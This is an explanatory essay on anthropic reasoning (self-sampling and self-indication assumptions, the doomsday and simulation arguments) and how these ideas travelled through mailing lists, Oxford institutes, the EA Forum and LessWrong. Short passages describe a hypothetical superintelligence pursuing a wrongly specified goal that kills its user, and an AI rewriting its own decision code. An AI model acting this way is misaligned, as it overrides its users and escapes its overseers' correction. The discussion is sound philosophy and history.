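# How anthropic arguments entered rationalist and effective-altruist reasoning about AI

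## What are anthropic arguments, and which assumptions do they rest on?

Anthropic arguments are inferences from the fact that we exist, and from when and where we find ourselves. They come from cosmology and philosophy and have no connection with the AI company Anthropic. The best known is the doomsday argument, the claim that our early place among all the humans who will ever live makes a short human future more likely. Two others have drawn attention from people who worry about artificial intelligence. The simulation argument concerns the chance that we live inside a computer simulation, and the "anthropic shadow" argument is that humanity's survival so far hides how dangerous its past was. All three found an audience on LessWrong, a web forum devoted to careful reasoning, and among effective altruists, who use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists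 are longtermists, who hold that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. A sound argument that this future will probably be short would change what they ought to do.

### Selection effects

Suppose you catch a hundred fish in a pond and every one is longer than six inches. That is good evidence that the pond holds few smaller fish, but only if your net could have caught them. If they slip through the mesh, catching more fish doesn't help. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, takes this example from the physicist Arthur Eddington and uses it to introduce a similar limit on our evidence. Every observation needs an observer, so we can only collect data from situations that contain one. Bostrom calls this limit an observation selection effect.

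His first case is the origin of intelligent life. The fact that intelligent life evolved on Earth doesn't show that it evolves easily on planets like Earth, because anyone who asks the question comes from a planet where it did evolve, however rare such planets are. Our existence therefore fits "intelligent life is common" and "intelligent life is rare" equally well, so long as both hypotheses predict some intelligent life somewhere. Polling every alien species in the cosmos wouldn't help, because they would all report that intelligent life had evolved on their planets too. Our existence does count against the hypothesis that intelligent life is so improbable that the whole universe should have contained none.

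Despite their name, anthropic arguments don't have much to do with human beings as such. The cosmologist Brandon Carter, who coined the term "anthropic principle" in 1974, regrets not having picked a better word, according to *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, an online version of the book's opening chapter.

### The self-sampling assumption

To correct for a filter, you need a rule for getting from the number and location of observers to what you should expect to see. Bostrom's rule is the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which you reason as if you were a random observer from all those in your reference class in the actual world. The reference class is the set of observers from which you count yourself as drawn. The randomness is a device for setting probabilities, and SSA doesn't require you to believe that you were literally picked at random.

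In simple cases the rule looks like common sense. Bostrom imagines a world consisting of a dungeon with a hundred cells, each holding one prisoner. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. You are a prisoner and cannot see your cell's colour. You should be 90% confident that it is blue, and if all the prisoners share one level of confidence, 90% is the only level at which no bookmaker could guarantee a profit from them as a group. The philosopher John Leslie applies the same idea across time. An experimenter plans to give emeralds to three people in one century and to five thousand people in a later one. You have an emerald and do not know which century you are in. You should bet on the later one, because if everyone with an emerald did so, five thousand would win and three would lose.

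Bostrom also has a more serious argument, from the practice of science. If the universe is large enough, every possible observation gets made somewhere, even if only by a deluded mind that formed by chance out of thermal noise. Suppose one theory puts the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation that fills space, at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and another puts it at 3.1. In a big enough universe, both theories make it practically certain that somebody will measure 2.7, so the fact that somebody has measured it favours neither. Yet cosmologists do learn something from their measurements, and SSA explains how. On the first theory nearly all observers who take the measurement get 2.7, while on the second only a tiny deluded minority do, so *our* getting 2.7 is much more probable on the first.

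In all these cases, the competing hypotheses agree on how many observers exist, or the difference doesn't matter. Problems arise when they disagree and the difference does matter. Bostrom's test case is the "incubator", a machine that tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world. On tails it creates one man, with a black beard. On heads it creates two men in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. Suppose you wake in a dark room, knowing all this. Under SSA, the probability that the coin fell tails is one half. When the lights come on, you see that your beard is black. A white beard would have proved that the coin fell heads, so seeing a black one raises the probability of tails, in this case to two thirds.

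This seems harmless enough. Yet anyone who accepts it has accepted nearly everything the doomsday argument needs.

### The doomsday argument

A similar example uses birth ranks instead of beards. Your birth rank is your place in the sequence of all human births, and Bostrom puts the rank of people alive at the start of this century at around 60 billion. Suppose there are two hypotheses about how many humans will ever live, 200 billion and 200 trillion, and you find them equally likely before you consider your own rank.

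Under SSA you reason as if you were a random draw from all humans. If there will be 200 billion humans, the chance of drawing your particular rank is one in 200 billion. If there will be 200 trillion, the chance is a thousand times smaller. Even odds between the two hypotheses therefore become 1,000 to 1 in favour of the short future, or about 99.9%. Your exact rank does not matter, provided that it is below 200 billion and so possible on both hypotheses. Bostrom's own worked example starts with a 5% probability for the smaller total, and the same shift raises it to about 98%.

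The general rule is to multiply the prior odds on the shorter future by the ratio of the larger population to the smaller. If that ratio is a thousand, someone who began at a million to one in favour of the long future would still favour it at a thousand to one. The argument therefore never proves that doom is near, as Leslie, who first set it out clearly in print in 1989, insists. He also rejects fatalism, because if the risk is greater than we thought, we have more reason to reduce it.

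A "short" future could still last centuries. If 200 billion people are ever born, 140 billion births are still to come, which would take more than nine centuries with a steady population of 12 billion and lives of 80 years. The argument mainly counts against enormous futures, such as one in which our descendants settle the galaxy, and the penalty it applies grows in exact proportion to the population. Joseph Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, an Oxford doctoral thesis on problems for longtermism, points out that you therefore cannot restore a large expected number of future people by imagining an even more populous future.

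A common objection to anthropic arguments is that we know too much about ourselves to count as random samples. Bostrom answers with an urn of numbered balls. Drawing ball number 7 is some evidence that the urn does not hold millions, and studying the ball under a microscope for a year would not weaken that evidence. But extra knowledge does matter when it bears directly on the hypothesis. For example, a Swede reading a Swedish newspaper on the Stockholm underground should not conclude that he is probably American because there are more Americans.

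A cruder version of the argument, proposed by the astrophysicist Richard Gott in 1993, fails because it ignores everything we know about a thing besides its age. Gott argued that if there is nothing special about the moment at which you observe something, then with 95% confidence its future will last between one thirty-ninth and thirty-nine times as long as its past. He had seen the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and its fall came within the predicted range. Applied to 60 billion past births, the formula yields between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion more, and Gott put the chance that we colonise the galaxy at about one in a billion at most. But as Bostrom remarks, a member of a gang that plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight should not estimate its future from its age. Leslie's version avoids this mistake because it begins with prior probabilities, which can take account of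 evidence about asteroids, wars and technology.

### The self-indication assumption

Several critics independently found the same way out of the doomsday argument. If more people exist, there are more people you might have been, so perhaps your existing at all is evidence for a large population, which the doomsday argument leaves out. The self-indication assumption, or SIA, takes this evidence into account. You reason as under SSA, but first you give each possible world extra weight in proportion to how many observers like you it contains.

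In the doomsday case, that extra weight favours the long future by 1,000 to 1, because that future contains a thousand times as many people. Your low birth rank then favours the short future by 1,000 to 1, so the two factors cancel and your original probabilities are unchanged.

| | 200 billion humans | 200 trillion humans |
|---|---|---|
| Odds beforehand | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of your particular birth rank | 1 in 200 billion | 1 in 200 trillion |
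| Odds afterwards under SSA | 1,000 | 1 |
| SIA's initial weighting | 1 | 1,000 |
| Odds afterwards under SIA | 1 | 1 |

A LessWrong post, *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, describes the two rules as procedures for predicting what you will see. Under SSA, you draw a universe at random according to its prior probability, ignoring empty ones, and then draw an observer from it. Under SIA, the first draw weights each universe by its prior probability times its population. In the incubator, a follower of SIA who is still in the dark gives tails a probability of one third, because heads creates two people. Learning that they have a black beard raises that probability to one half, the same as the fair coin's prior probability.

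Carlsmith's notation brings out something else. Let *n* be the number of observers in a world who have exactly your evidence, and *r* the number in your reference class. Then, before rescaling so that everything adds up to one:

- SSA: new weight of a world = prior probability × *n* ÷ *r*
- SIA: new weight of a world = prior probability × *n*

In the doomsday case, your evidence includes your birth rank, and only one person has that rank whichever hypothesis is true. So *n* is 1 in both worlds, and SIA leaves their probabilities unchanged. Under SSA the two worlds differ only in *r*, and that difference produces the entire thousandfold shift. The doomsday argument therefore depends on a decision about who belongs in the reference class.

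### What each rule costs

The choice of reference class is SSA's weak spot. In a variant of the incubator case, the second room holds a rock on heads instead of a white-bearded man. You know you are the black-bearded man in the first room. Bostrom agrees that your confidence in heads should now be one half, whereas with a second man in the other room it would have been one third. So your confidence about a coin toss depends on whether something you know you are not belongs in your reference class. Rocks are easy to exclude, but Carlsmith gives a harder case, in which God creates one human and nine chimpanzees on heads, and ten humans on tails. You wake up human. The probability of heads is one in eleven if chimpanzees are in your reference class and one half if they are not. Under SIA it is one in eleven either way, because *r* does not appear in the formula.

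Bostrom's list of borderline members of the reference class includes chimpanzees, Neanderthals, people who have never thought about SSA, posthumans and superintelligent computers. The last two matter a great deal for the doomsday argument. If our successors are machines or heavily altered people, and they fall outside the class, then our early birth rank is evidence that there will be few more people like us, but not that civilisation will end.

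If the reference class includes only observers with exactly your evidence, *n* equals *r* in every world that contains you, and the doomsday shift disappears. But the cosmologists' result disappears too, because in a big universe every theory again predicts equally well that someone has your evidence. Bostrom rejects this narrowest class. A defensible class must lie somewhere between it and "all observers", but people disagree about where.

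SSA also makes some very odd predictions. Bostrom imagines Adam and Eve, who know that if they have a child, billions of people will descend from them. They resolve to have one unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. Ordinarily, the chance of this happening would be perhaps one in ten thousand. But if the deer does not come, Adam and Eve will be the first two of billions of people, which under SSA is far more improbable than the deer appearing. SSA therefore implies that they should be confident the deer will come. Bostrom tries hard to make such results acceptable, while Carlsmith treats a similar case as a reason to give SSA up. In his example, a rolling boulder leaps out of a puppy's way because somebody has formed the right intention.

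SIA avoids these problems but has another, which Bostrom calls the presumptuous philosopher. In his thought experiment, physicists have narrowed the final theory of the universe down to two candidates. The first implies that the cosmos contains a trillion trillion observers, and the second implies a trillion trillion trillion. Physical considerations favour neither, and the physicists are about to run a cheap experiment that will settle the matter. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because the second theory has a trillion times as many observers and is therefore about a trillion times more likely to be true. Under SIA the philosopher is right. In the doomsday case, knowing our birth rank offset SIA's preference for more observers, but nobody knows our rank among all observers in the cosmos. If the choice is between a finite universe and an infinite one, a follower of SIA becomes certain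 that the universe is infinite without running any experiment. Bostrom concludes that we should reject SIA.

Carlsmith defends SIA anyway. He grants that the presumptuous philosopher is a real problem and that infinite worlds cause SIA serious difficulty, but he thinks SSA is worse, and no more modest about science. The formulas support that last point. If two theories agree about humanity, but one adds a trillion times as many aliens to your reference class, then under SSA you should be almost certain that the theory with the extra aliens is false, again without making any observations. He concludes that the presumptuous philosopher is a bullet "we should consider biting", at least until someone finds a better theory.

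Neither rule is generally accepted, and even these two defenders hold theirs tentatively. Bostrom likens SSA to a ladder that one climbs and then kicks away, and later in his book he replaces it with a rule about moments of observers' lives, under which the reference class can differ from one moment to another. He uses this freedom to resist the doomsday argument, which he believes fails in the end. Carlsmith thinks this move does not work. He calls the theory that would beat both SSA and SIA "Anthropic Theory X", and does not claim to have found it. So anyone who reports a confident number from an anthropic argument has taken a side in an open dispute, whether or not they mention it.

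### The simulation argument and two related ideas

The simulation argument needs a weaker assumption than the doomsday argument. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) supposes that a technologically mature civilisation could run enormous numbers of detailed simulations of people like its own ancestors, and that the simulated people would be conscious. He argues that at least one of three things must then be true: almost no civilisations at our stage survive to reach that maturity, almost none of those that reach it choose to run many such simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation. If the third is true, we probably live in a simulation too. This last step resembles the dungeon example, in which you should think your cell is blue if nearly all the cells are blue and you cannot see yours. Bostrom's argument does not establish which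 of the three is true.

The Great Filter is whatever stops almost all lifeless matter from becoming a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. It may lie behind us, in some unlikely step of evolution, or still ahead. The anthropic shadow is the claim that the historical record understates the risk of extinction, because no one survives an extinction to record it.

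## How did these arguments reach the people who worried about AI?

The arguments spread through a small number of people who cared about both anthropic reasoning and AI, above all Nick Bostrom. Much of the early discussion took place on public mailing lists, so their spread is fairly easy to trace. It is harder to tell how much the arguments mattered to people's thinking about AI, because two ideas can share an author, a website or even a book without either supporting the other.

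### From a book on extinction to two mailing lists

Philosophers often call the doomsday argument the Carter–Leslie argument, after Brandon Carter, who thought of it, and John Leslie. Richard Gott published his cruder version in 1993. Leslie's book *The End of the World* followed in 1996 and covers the science and ethics of human extinction as well as the doomsday argument. *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom's survey of the ways humanity might end, cites the book for the argument, the world's stock of plutonium, the number of past mass extinctions and the ethics of extinction. Anyone who read Leslie's book to learn about threats to human survival would also have found the doomsday argument there.

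By 1998 the argument had reached the Extropians' list, an email forum for people who hoped that technology would free humans from ageing, death and the limits of their intelligence. That January, Wei Dai, a computer engineer and cryptographer, advertised his own list there. His message, *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list* (1998), invited people to discuss the idea that all possible universes exist. One topic he suggested was whether, before observing anything about the universe, we should expect it to contain infinitely many observers. He recommended three papers to start from, listing Bostrom's investigation of the doomsday argument first, then one by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber and one by the physicist Max Tegmark.

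That August, Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson argued about doomsday for several days on the Extropians' list, in a thread called "Doomsday Example". Hanson held that it makes sense to say you could have been a rock, and Bostrom pressed him to defend this. If you could have been a rock, then being a person is some evidence that the world contains many people, which works against the doomsday argument much as SIA's extra weighting does. Leslie had written that only observers belong in such calculations, because a heap of unconscious atoms observes nothing. Hanson disagreed. In a passage that Bostrom quoted back to him, he wrote that the universe "doesn't know whether we exist, and doesn't care", so our prior probabilities should follow physics.

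Bostrom answered with a thought experiment. An A universe contains ten humans and nothing else, while a B universe contains ten humans and a trillion trillion stones. A random process creates a thousand universes, each with a 10% chance of being an A and a 90% chance of being a B. About 900 will be B universes, so about 90% of all humans will live in one. If you know only this and that you are human, 90% confidence that you are in a B universe seems right. But suppose you could just as easily have been one of the stones. Being human would then be extremely unlikely in a B universe but certain in an A universe, so you should be almost certain that you are in an A. About 90% of humans who reasoned this way would be wrong. Hanson kept his view, and two days later he told the list he had summarised it in an essay with the file name "nodoom".

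In March 1999 Dai described a stranger case, a universe of twenty people. Ten of them each have a different number from 0 to 9. The other ten all have the same number, which is a digit of pi too far along for you to compute. You know only your own number and have to guess the digit. Dai thought you should guess your own number, and Bostrom agreed, because this follows from SSA, which here makes your number evidence about a mathematical fact. Whatever the digit is, eleven of the twenty people have it, so a person picked at random who guesses their own number has a 55% chance of being right, compared with 10% for a blind guess.

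Within weeks Dai was attacking SSA on the grounds that you cannot be equally likely to be any one of infinitely many observers, because no probability distribution is uniform over an infinite list. If each observer gets a probability of zero, the total is zero, and if each gets the same positive probability, the total is infinite. In June 2002 he went further and sent both lists a message titled *self-sampling assumption is incorrect*, but he retracted it later that month. He explained that he had forgotten game theory, which you need when two copies of the same person both make choices. In his example, if both copies choose option 1, the person wins a television and a stereo. If both choose option 2, the person wins two televisions, one of them worse than the other. The value of one copy's choice depends on what the other chooses, so a copy that only considers which of the two it might be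 and averages the prizes can choose wrongly.

The idea that some anthropic puzzles are really about what to do, not what to believe, later became important on LessWrong. Dai could plausibly have brought it there. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists his posts to the Extropians list until 2003, to the everything-list until 2010 and to LessWrong from 2009. But these dates don't show that anyone else on LessWrong got the idea from the retraction he emailed in 2002, and other people could easily have reached it on their own.

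Bostrom also found readers for unfinished work through the lists. He put his 77,000-word doctoral thesis on selection effects online and asked for criticism. A subscriber to the everything-list eventually replied with a review, in a thread called *PhD-thesis on Observational Selection Effects*. The thesis's central rule was SSA in its simplest form, with every observer in the reference class.

### "Existential Risks"

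Bostrom's 2002 paper gave the field its name. He defined an existential risk as one that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He had presented an earlier version in 2001 at a Palo Alto meeting of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. He thanked Hanson, Leslie and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, among others, for comments. People who had argued about doomsday therefore helped shape the paper that set the agenda for research on extinction.

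Bostrom listed ways in which humanity might suddenly go extinct, roughly from most to least probable. The first four were deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in, and a badly programmed superintelligence. Although he meant the order as a basis for discussion rather than a firm claim, it is still odd that he ranked AI below a simulation shutdown. He knew that some readers would think it frivolous to put a philosophical hypothesis next to nuclear war, but he argued that leaving it out would be intellectually dishonest until somebody refuted the simulation argument.

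The entry on superintelligence is a few sentences long. In its example, we ask a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the whole solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The danger comes from giving the wrong goal to a machine powerful enough to achieve it, and the argument doesn't depend on anthropic reasoning.

Anthropic arguments come in later, when Bostrom asks how likely an existential disaster is. The direct way to estimate this is to assign a probability to each way things could go wrong and add them up. But that requires knowing things like how hard it is to defend against tiny self-replicating robots, or whether superintelligence will come before them. Bostrom therefore also considers what he calls indirect methods, which start from general features of the world and don't need detailed guesses about future technology. These methods were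 appealing because in 2002 nobody had a track record of superintelligent machines to study.

One indirect method uses the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens. Bostrom took up Hanson's idea of a Great Filter and concluded that if the filter is not in our past, we must fear it in our future. He thought that several steps in evolution might be improbable enough to explain why we see no aliens, so we could not yet conclude much from the argument. Finding traces of independent life on another planet would be bad news, because it would make a future filter more likely. He also warned that, because of selection effects, our ancestors' survival should not reassure us.

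Bostrom gave the simulation argument more weight. If you are confident that you do not live in a simulation, you should doubt that a future full of free, rich people with motives like ours is coming, because some of them would probably simulate their ancestors. He called this a pessimistic conclusion because it narrows the range of good futures we can reasonably expect.

He declined to use the doomsday argument because, he wrote, it might be sound in theory but our situation does not meet some of the conditions for applying it.

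Bostrom then wrote that, in his opinion, it would be misguided to put the chance of existential disaster below 25%. He said that the indirect arguments added important constraints but that he had no room for the details, and he did not calculate the figure from any of them in the paper. The claim that matters most for AI is that the worst risks come from our own technology. Bostrom explicitly based it on direct considerations and left open whether indirect ones supported it further. He even included superintelligence among the technologies worth speeding up, because it could help us with other dangers, such as nanotechnology. Readers of the paper therefore found anthropic arguments and AI discussed together, but Bostrom did not infer the danger of AI from our place among observers.

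### Oxford and the blogs

In 2005 James Martin, who had made his fortune writing about computing, gave the University of Oxford more than £70 million. According to *The misfit prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, a small part of this money helped start the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom founded and ran. The best account of what happened there is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* by Sandberg (2024), an insider who warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. In its first years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides its director, and they spent much of their time on the ethics of human enhancement, partly because they could get grants for it. Anthropic reasoning was relevant to their other two interests, the risks that threaten humanity and how to think well about such uncertain subjects.

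An early example is a 2005 paper in which Bostrom and Tegmark showed how to put an upper limit on the rate of certain speculative catastrophes while correcting for the fact that nobody would survive to observe them. Dai had put both men on his reading list seven years earlier. Tegmark later co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised influential conferences on AI in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar in 2017, and FHI's researchers took part in both. These personal connections are well documented, but they don't show that anyone at Asilomar worried about AI because of arguments about selection effects.

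FHI, whose director had written the standard book on anthropic reasoning, also helped create the audience for these arguments. In November 2006 it launched Overcoming Bias, a group blog about rationality and the future. Its writers included Hanson, an FHI research associate, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher who had been warning for years that superintelligence could be catastrophic. Sandberg calls the blog a seed for LessWrong, which grew out of it in 2009, while Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal site. LessWrong became the main forum for people worried about AI, and its readers were soon inventing anthropic puzzles of their own.

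The 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Ćirković, included a chapter by Ćirković on observation selection effects and another by Yudkowsky on artificial intelligence. FHI held a conference on the same theme that year, where AI was one of several topics and Yudkowsky was one of the speakers. Sandberg regards the book and the conference as milestones in building an academic community around these risks. However, Yudkowsky's chapter is about what a powerful machine might do and why people misjudge it, and its argument does not depend on SSA.

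Anthropic arguments are also absent from Sandberg's account of FHI's turn towards AI, which he attributes to the discovery that controlling superintelligent systems was a much deeper problem than anyone there had expected. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risk in general, and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*, his bestseller of 2014. FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI in January 2011 and hired technical researchers on AI safety in 2011 and 2012.

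FHI also continued anthropic research, most notably in the 2010 paper by Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom that introduced the term "anthropic shadow". But this research never became FHI's main focus. Sandberg writes that such ideas offer a "tantalizing hope" of reducing uncertainty but are also "philosophically controversial". His list of a dozen foundational concepts from FHI includes information hazards and whole brain emulation, but not observation selection effects.

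### Effective altruists take over the questions

FHI and effective altruism developed alongside each other. Toby Ord, who worked at FHI, and the philosopher William MacAskill were among the movement's founders in Oxford. Sandberg describes a good deal of exchange between FHI and the movement, and he includes "taking humanity's position in the universe seriously" among the ideas that effective altruists picked up from FHI.

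Entries on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, refer readers to earlier writing on these arguments. The entry on *Anthropics* recommends one item of further reading, LessWrong's article on observation selection effects. The entry on *Anthropic shadow* cites the 2010 paper, but the forum's readers don't necessarily accept the idea. Of the six posts under that entry, the one with the most votes links to a paper that rejects it.

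That paper came from the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which opened at Oxford in January 2018 to do academic research on how to do the most good. According to the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*, GPI received an initial grant of £2 million from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective-altruist causes, and a promise of another £2 million from two private donors. Open Philanthropy was also FHI's most important funder. The two institutes were close. In *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*, Greaves, MacAskill et al. (2020) thank numerous colleagues at FHI for their help.

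GPI's philosophers wrote about all three of the main anthropic arguments, often to criticize them. Andreas Mogensen's *Doomsday rings twice* (2019) discusses a new version of the doomsday argument. Our era looks like a crucial point in history. If humanity has a long future that depends on what we do now, then we are among the most important people who will ever live, which is very unlikely on the face of it. So perhaps the future is short. Mogensen calls this a descendant of the Carter–Leslie argument and thinks it avoids the original's crucial flaw. We could instead become much less confident that we can affect the long-run future, but either conclusion is uncomfortable for a longtermist.

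Mogensen's colleague Teruji Thomas was more hostile to the older arguments. In *Doomsday and objective chance* (2021), Thomas starts from the principle that your confidence in something should usually match its known chance, refines it to handle some awkward cases, and uses the result to counter the doomsday argument. A link to his later paper, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), was popular on the EA Forum. In it, he argues that the impossibility of observing our own extinction does not bias estimates from the historical record. He has also written on the simulation argument. These papers show that anthropic arguments reached effective altruism's leading academic institute, where researchers treated them as problems rather than settled results.

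The Global Priorities Institute's *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) treats them in the same way. A short passage on "self-locating beliefs", meaning beliefs about who, where or when you are, cites Carter, Gott, Leslie and Bostrom, so the source of the ideas is explicit. GPI's philosophers ask what we should make of the doomsday argument, and they note that the answer would affect how we think about future harms and about work to reduce existential risk. They also ask what practical difference the simulation argument would make if it were sound, and whether our own position is evidence for or against our living at the hinge of history. The passage does not mention AI, which has its own section in the agenda. It appears among general issues, most of which the philosophers say are not specific research priorities for the institute.

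### After the closures

Both institutes have since closed. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from raising money or hiring in 2020, announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and closed the institute on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". The faculty has not publicly given its side, according to the philosophy news site Daily Nous, so the closure is weak evidence about the quality of the research. In a LessWrong thread about the closure, one commenter called GPI the closest thing to FHI left at Oxford. GPI closed at the end of July 2025 and left its remaining questions to "a community of interested researchers".

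FHI's AI governance team, by then the largest in the institute, had already left the university in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Anthropic reasoning doesn't seem to have got an organisation of its own, and in 2025 and 2026 it is mostly individuals who work on it. Bostrom is now principal researcher at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, according to a biographical note. Papers by philosophers who used to work at GPI still circulate, some in journals and some only as working papers. The EA Forum still gets occasional contributions from outside academia, such as a May 2025 post that links to a blogger's essay on datasets that change the odds that you exist.

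## What did LessWrong make of anthropic puzzles?

Philosophers usually ask what an anthropic puzzle should lead you to believe. In 2009, LessWrong's first year, its contributors asked instead what you should do, given that every copy of you will decide as you do. The two questions are distinct, since two people may disagree about the probability that a coin fell heads and still place the same bets, or agree on it and bet differently because they care about different people.

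Anyone thinking about AI had a practical reason to be interested in these puzzles. Human duplicates exist only in thought experiments, but a computer program is easy to copy, and the copies will respond in the same way to the same input. An advanced program might also rewrite itself. If it can predict that a future observation will make it abandon the plan it now thinks best, it has a reason to change its own code before that happens. The LessWrong wiki's entry on *updateless decision theory* argues for sorting out the theory before building a powerful AI because such self-modification is risky.

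### Winning the lottery by copying yourself

In *The Anthropic Trilemma* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a problem that has been "gnawing" at him for years and that he doesn't know how to solve. Suppose you are a computer program. You buy a lottery ticket with a one in a billion chance of winning, and your computer suspends you just before the draw. If the ticket wins, the computer makes a trillion copies of you, wakes them for ten seconds so that they learn they won, and then merges them back into a single program. If the ticket loses, the computer just wakes you up. The draw depends on a quantum event, so if reality splits into branches at such events, as some physicists believe, every ticket wins in some branch.

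If a trillion copies have a trillion times as much experience as one, the copying outweighs the odds against winning by a thousand to one, and you should be about 99.9% sure that you will wake to see that you have won. You seem to have changed your luck by using a little computing power, although an outside observer would notice nothing odd. Yudkowsky calls this having "anthropic psychic powers".

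You could accept that you have these powers, but Yudkowsky was reluctant to. When he put the problem to Nick Bostrom, Bostrom suggested that you should expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen, once the copies have merged. But someone who has won after five seconds will almost certainly still have won ten seconds later, so the ordinary rules of probability don't allow you to expect both. A more drastic option is to give up the idea of a personal future, so that there is no sense in which you will be yourself in five seconds rather than Britney Spears. Yudkowsky couldn't quite believe this either. It would mean that, if he were really selfish, he could jump off a cliff without worrying because a different person would hit the ground, and he doubted that he could.

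You could also deny that running the same program many times adds any experience. This brings back the problem of Boltzmann brains, the deluded minds in a big universe. If repetitions add no experience, it is hard to see why we should expect orderly experiences rather than deluded ones. Denying that repetitions matter might not even stop the lottery trick, because the computer could show each copy a slightly different scene and make it forget the difference before the copies merge.

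Finally, Yudkowsky observed that quantum branching, the only kind of splitting we have much experience of, avoids the problem because the branches' total weight stays the same however often they split or merge. He couldn't see how a similar rule would work for computers, where the number of processors running a mind can go up or down. He left his "trilemma", which has five horns, unsolved and said he would be "extremely impressed" if LessWrong found a solution. Many commenters thought the answer was obvious but disagreed about what it was.

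### The green rooms

*Outlawing Anthropics*, another of Yudkowsky's 2009 posts, is easier to state precisely because it involves a definite bet. An experimenter looks up a binary digit of pi that you don't know and uses it as a coin toss. If it counts as heads, 18 copies of you wake in green rooms and 2 in red rooms. If it counts as tails, the numbers are reversed. You wake in a green room.

By the usual reasoning, you should now be 90% confident of heads, since 18 of the 20 copies see green if the coin landed heads and only 2 do if it landed tails. SSA and SIA agree about this, provided that your reference class contains all the copies. There are 20 copies either way, so SIA's extra weighting changes nothing.

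The experimenter then asks everyone in a green room whether he should pay $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each copy in a red room. He will do it only if they all say yes. You care about all your copies equally, and you know that those in green rooms will answer as you do.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Copies in green rooms | 18 | 2 |
| Copies in red rooms | 2 | 18 |
| Total result of "yes" | +$12 | −$52 |
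| Probability before the experiment | 50% | 50% |
| Probability after seeing green | 90% | 10% |

Before the experiment, a plan to say yes is worth (50% × $12) − (50% × $52), or −$20. After you wake up in a green room, it seems to be worth (90% × $12) − (10% × $52), or +$5.60. So you would plan to refuse but then accept, even though you knew all along that some of your copies would wake up in green rooms.

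The conflict also arises for an agent that doesn't care about its copies. Yudkowsky described one that only wants paperclips to exist. If it says yes, one paperclip is created on heads and three are destroyed on tails. The expected value of saying yes is −1 paperclip beforehand and +0.6 after seeing green. He concluded that a decision system that updates on this sort of evidence would want to rewrite itself to stop doing so.

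Yudkowsky still didn't want to throw out anthropic reasoning. *Forcing Anthropics*, a related post, uses more extreme numbers. If the digit is 1, a billion copies wake in green rooms and one in a red room, and if it is 0, the numbers are reversed. If you wake in a red room, it is very hard to believe that you have learned nothing about the digit. We use similar reasoning to conclude that we are not Boltzmann brains, and Yudkowsky did not want to build an AI that thought it was one.

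Bostrom suggested that you could keep the 90% by dividing responsibility among the people who jointly cause an outcome, so that each of 18 people is responsible for an eighteenth of it and each of two people for half. With the dollar amounts, the sum in the green room becomes (90% × $12 ÷ 18) − (10% × $52 ÷ 2), which is −$2, so you refuse as planned. Yudkowsky's first reaction was "Ewwww", but the arithmetic works. Seeing green moves the odds from even to nine to one because there are nine times as many copies in green rooms on heads as on tails, and dividing responsibility removes that same factor of nine.

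Then a commenter called Psy-Kosh showed that the puzzle doesn't need copies. Twenty ordinary people each draw a marble from a bucket, without putting it back. The bucket holds either 18 green marbles and 2 red, or 2 green and 18 red. Everyone who draws green has to answer the experimenter's question, with the same payments as before. Yudkowsky agreed that this was the same problem, and that anyone who drew a green marble should be 90% confident that the bucket was mostly green.

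If the game is played a thousand times and each bucket turns up 500 times, ten thousand people draw green marbles. Nine thousand of them draw from the mostly green bucket, so each is right to be 90% confident that the bucket is mostly green. But if they always say yes, the players lose $20,000 in total. If each person with a green marble instead made a private bet, winning $1 if the bucket is mostly green and losing $3 if it isn't, together they would gain $6,000. The 90% is therefore correct as a belief, but it is a mistake to use it to calculate the value of a single joint decision, as though the group made that decision eighteen times on heads and twice on tails. The marble version also weakens Yudkowsky's original conclusion, because a problem that also arises with marbles and buckets is not a special reason to distrust anthropic reasoning.

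### Deciding without updating

Wei Dai already had a theory that gives the right answer in the green room. He published it in *Towards a New Decision Theory* on LessWrong on 13 August 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. It later became known as updateless decision theory (UDT).

Dai invites the reader to take the place of an AI's decision algorithm. You know your own source code, and you receive an input containing all your memories and sense data. You have to choose an output. Ordinarily, you would use the input to rule out some possible worlds and then choose the best action for the worlds that remain. Dai's algorithm keeps the probabilities it started with. It looks for every place, in every world it cares about, where something runs the same algorithm on the same input. Then it gives each possible output a value:

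- value of an output = the sum, over all possible worlds, of (starting probability × how good that world is if the algorithm gives that output)

In the experiment with the rooms, the input is "green". Answering yes gains $12 in the heads world and loses $52 in the tails world. Each world has a starting probability of one half, so the expected value of yes is −$20, and the algorithm outputs "no" both before and after the copies wake. The calculation doesn't require estimating which copy is running the algorithm.

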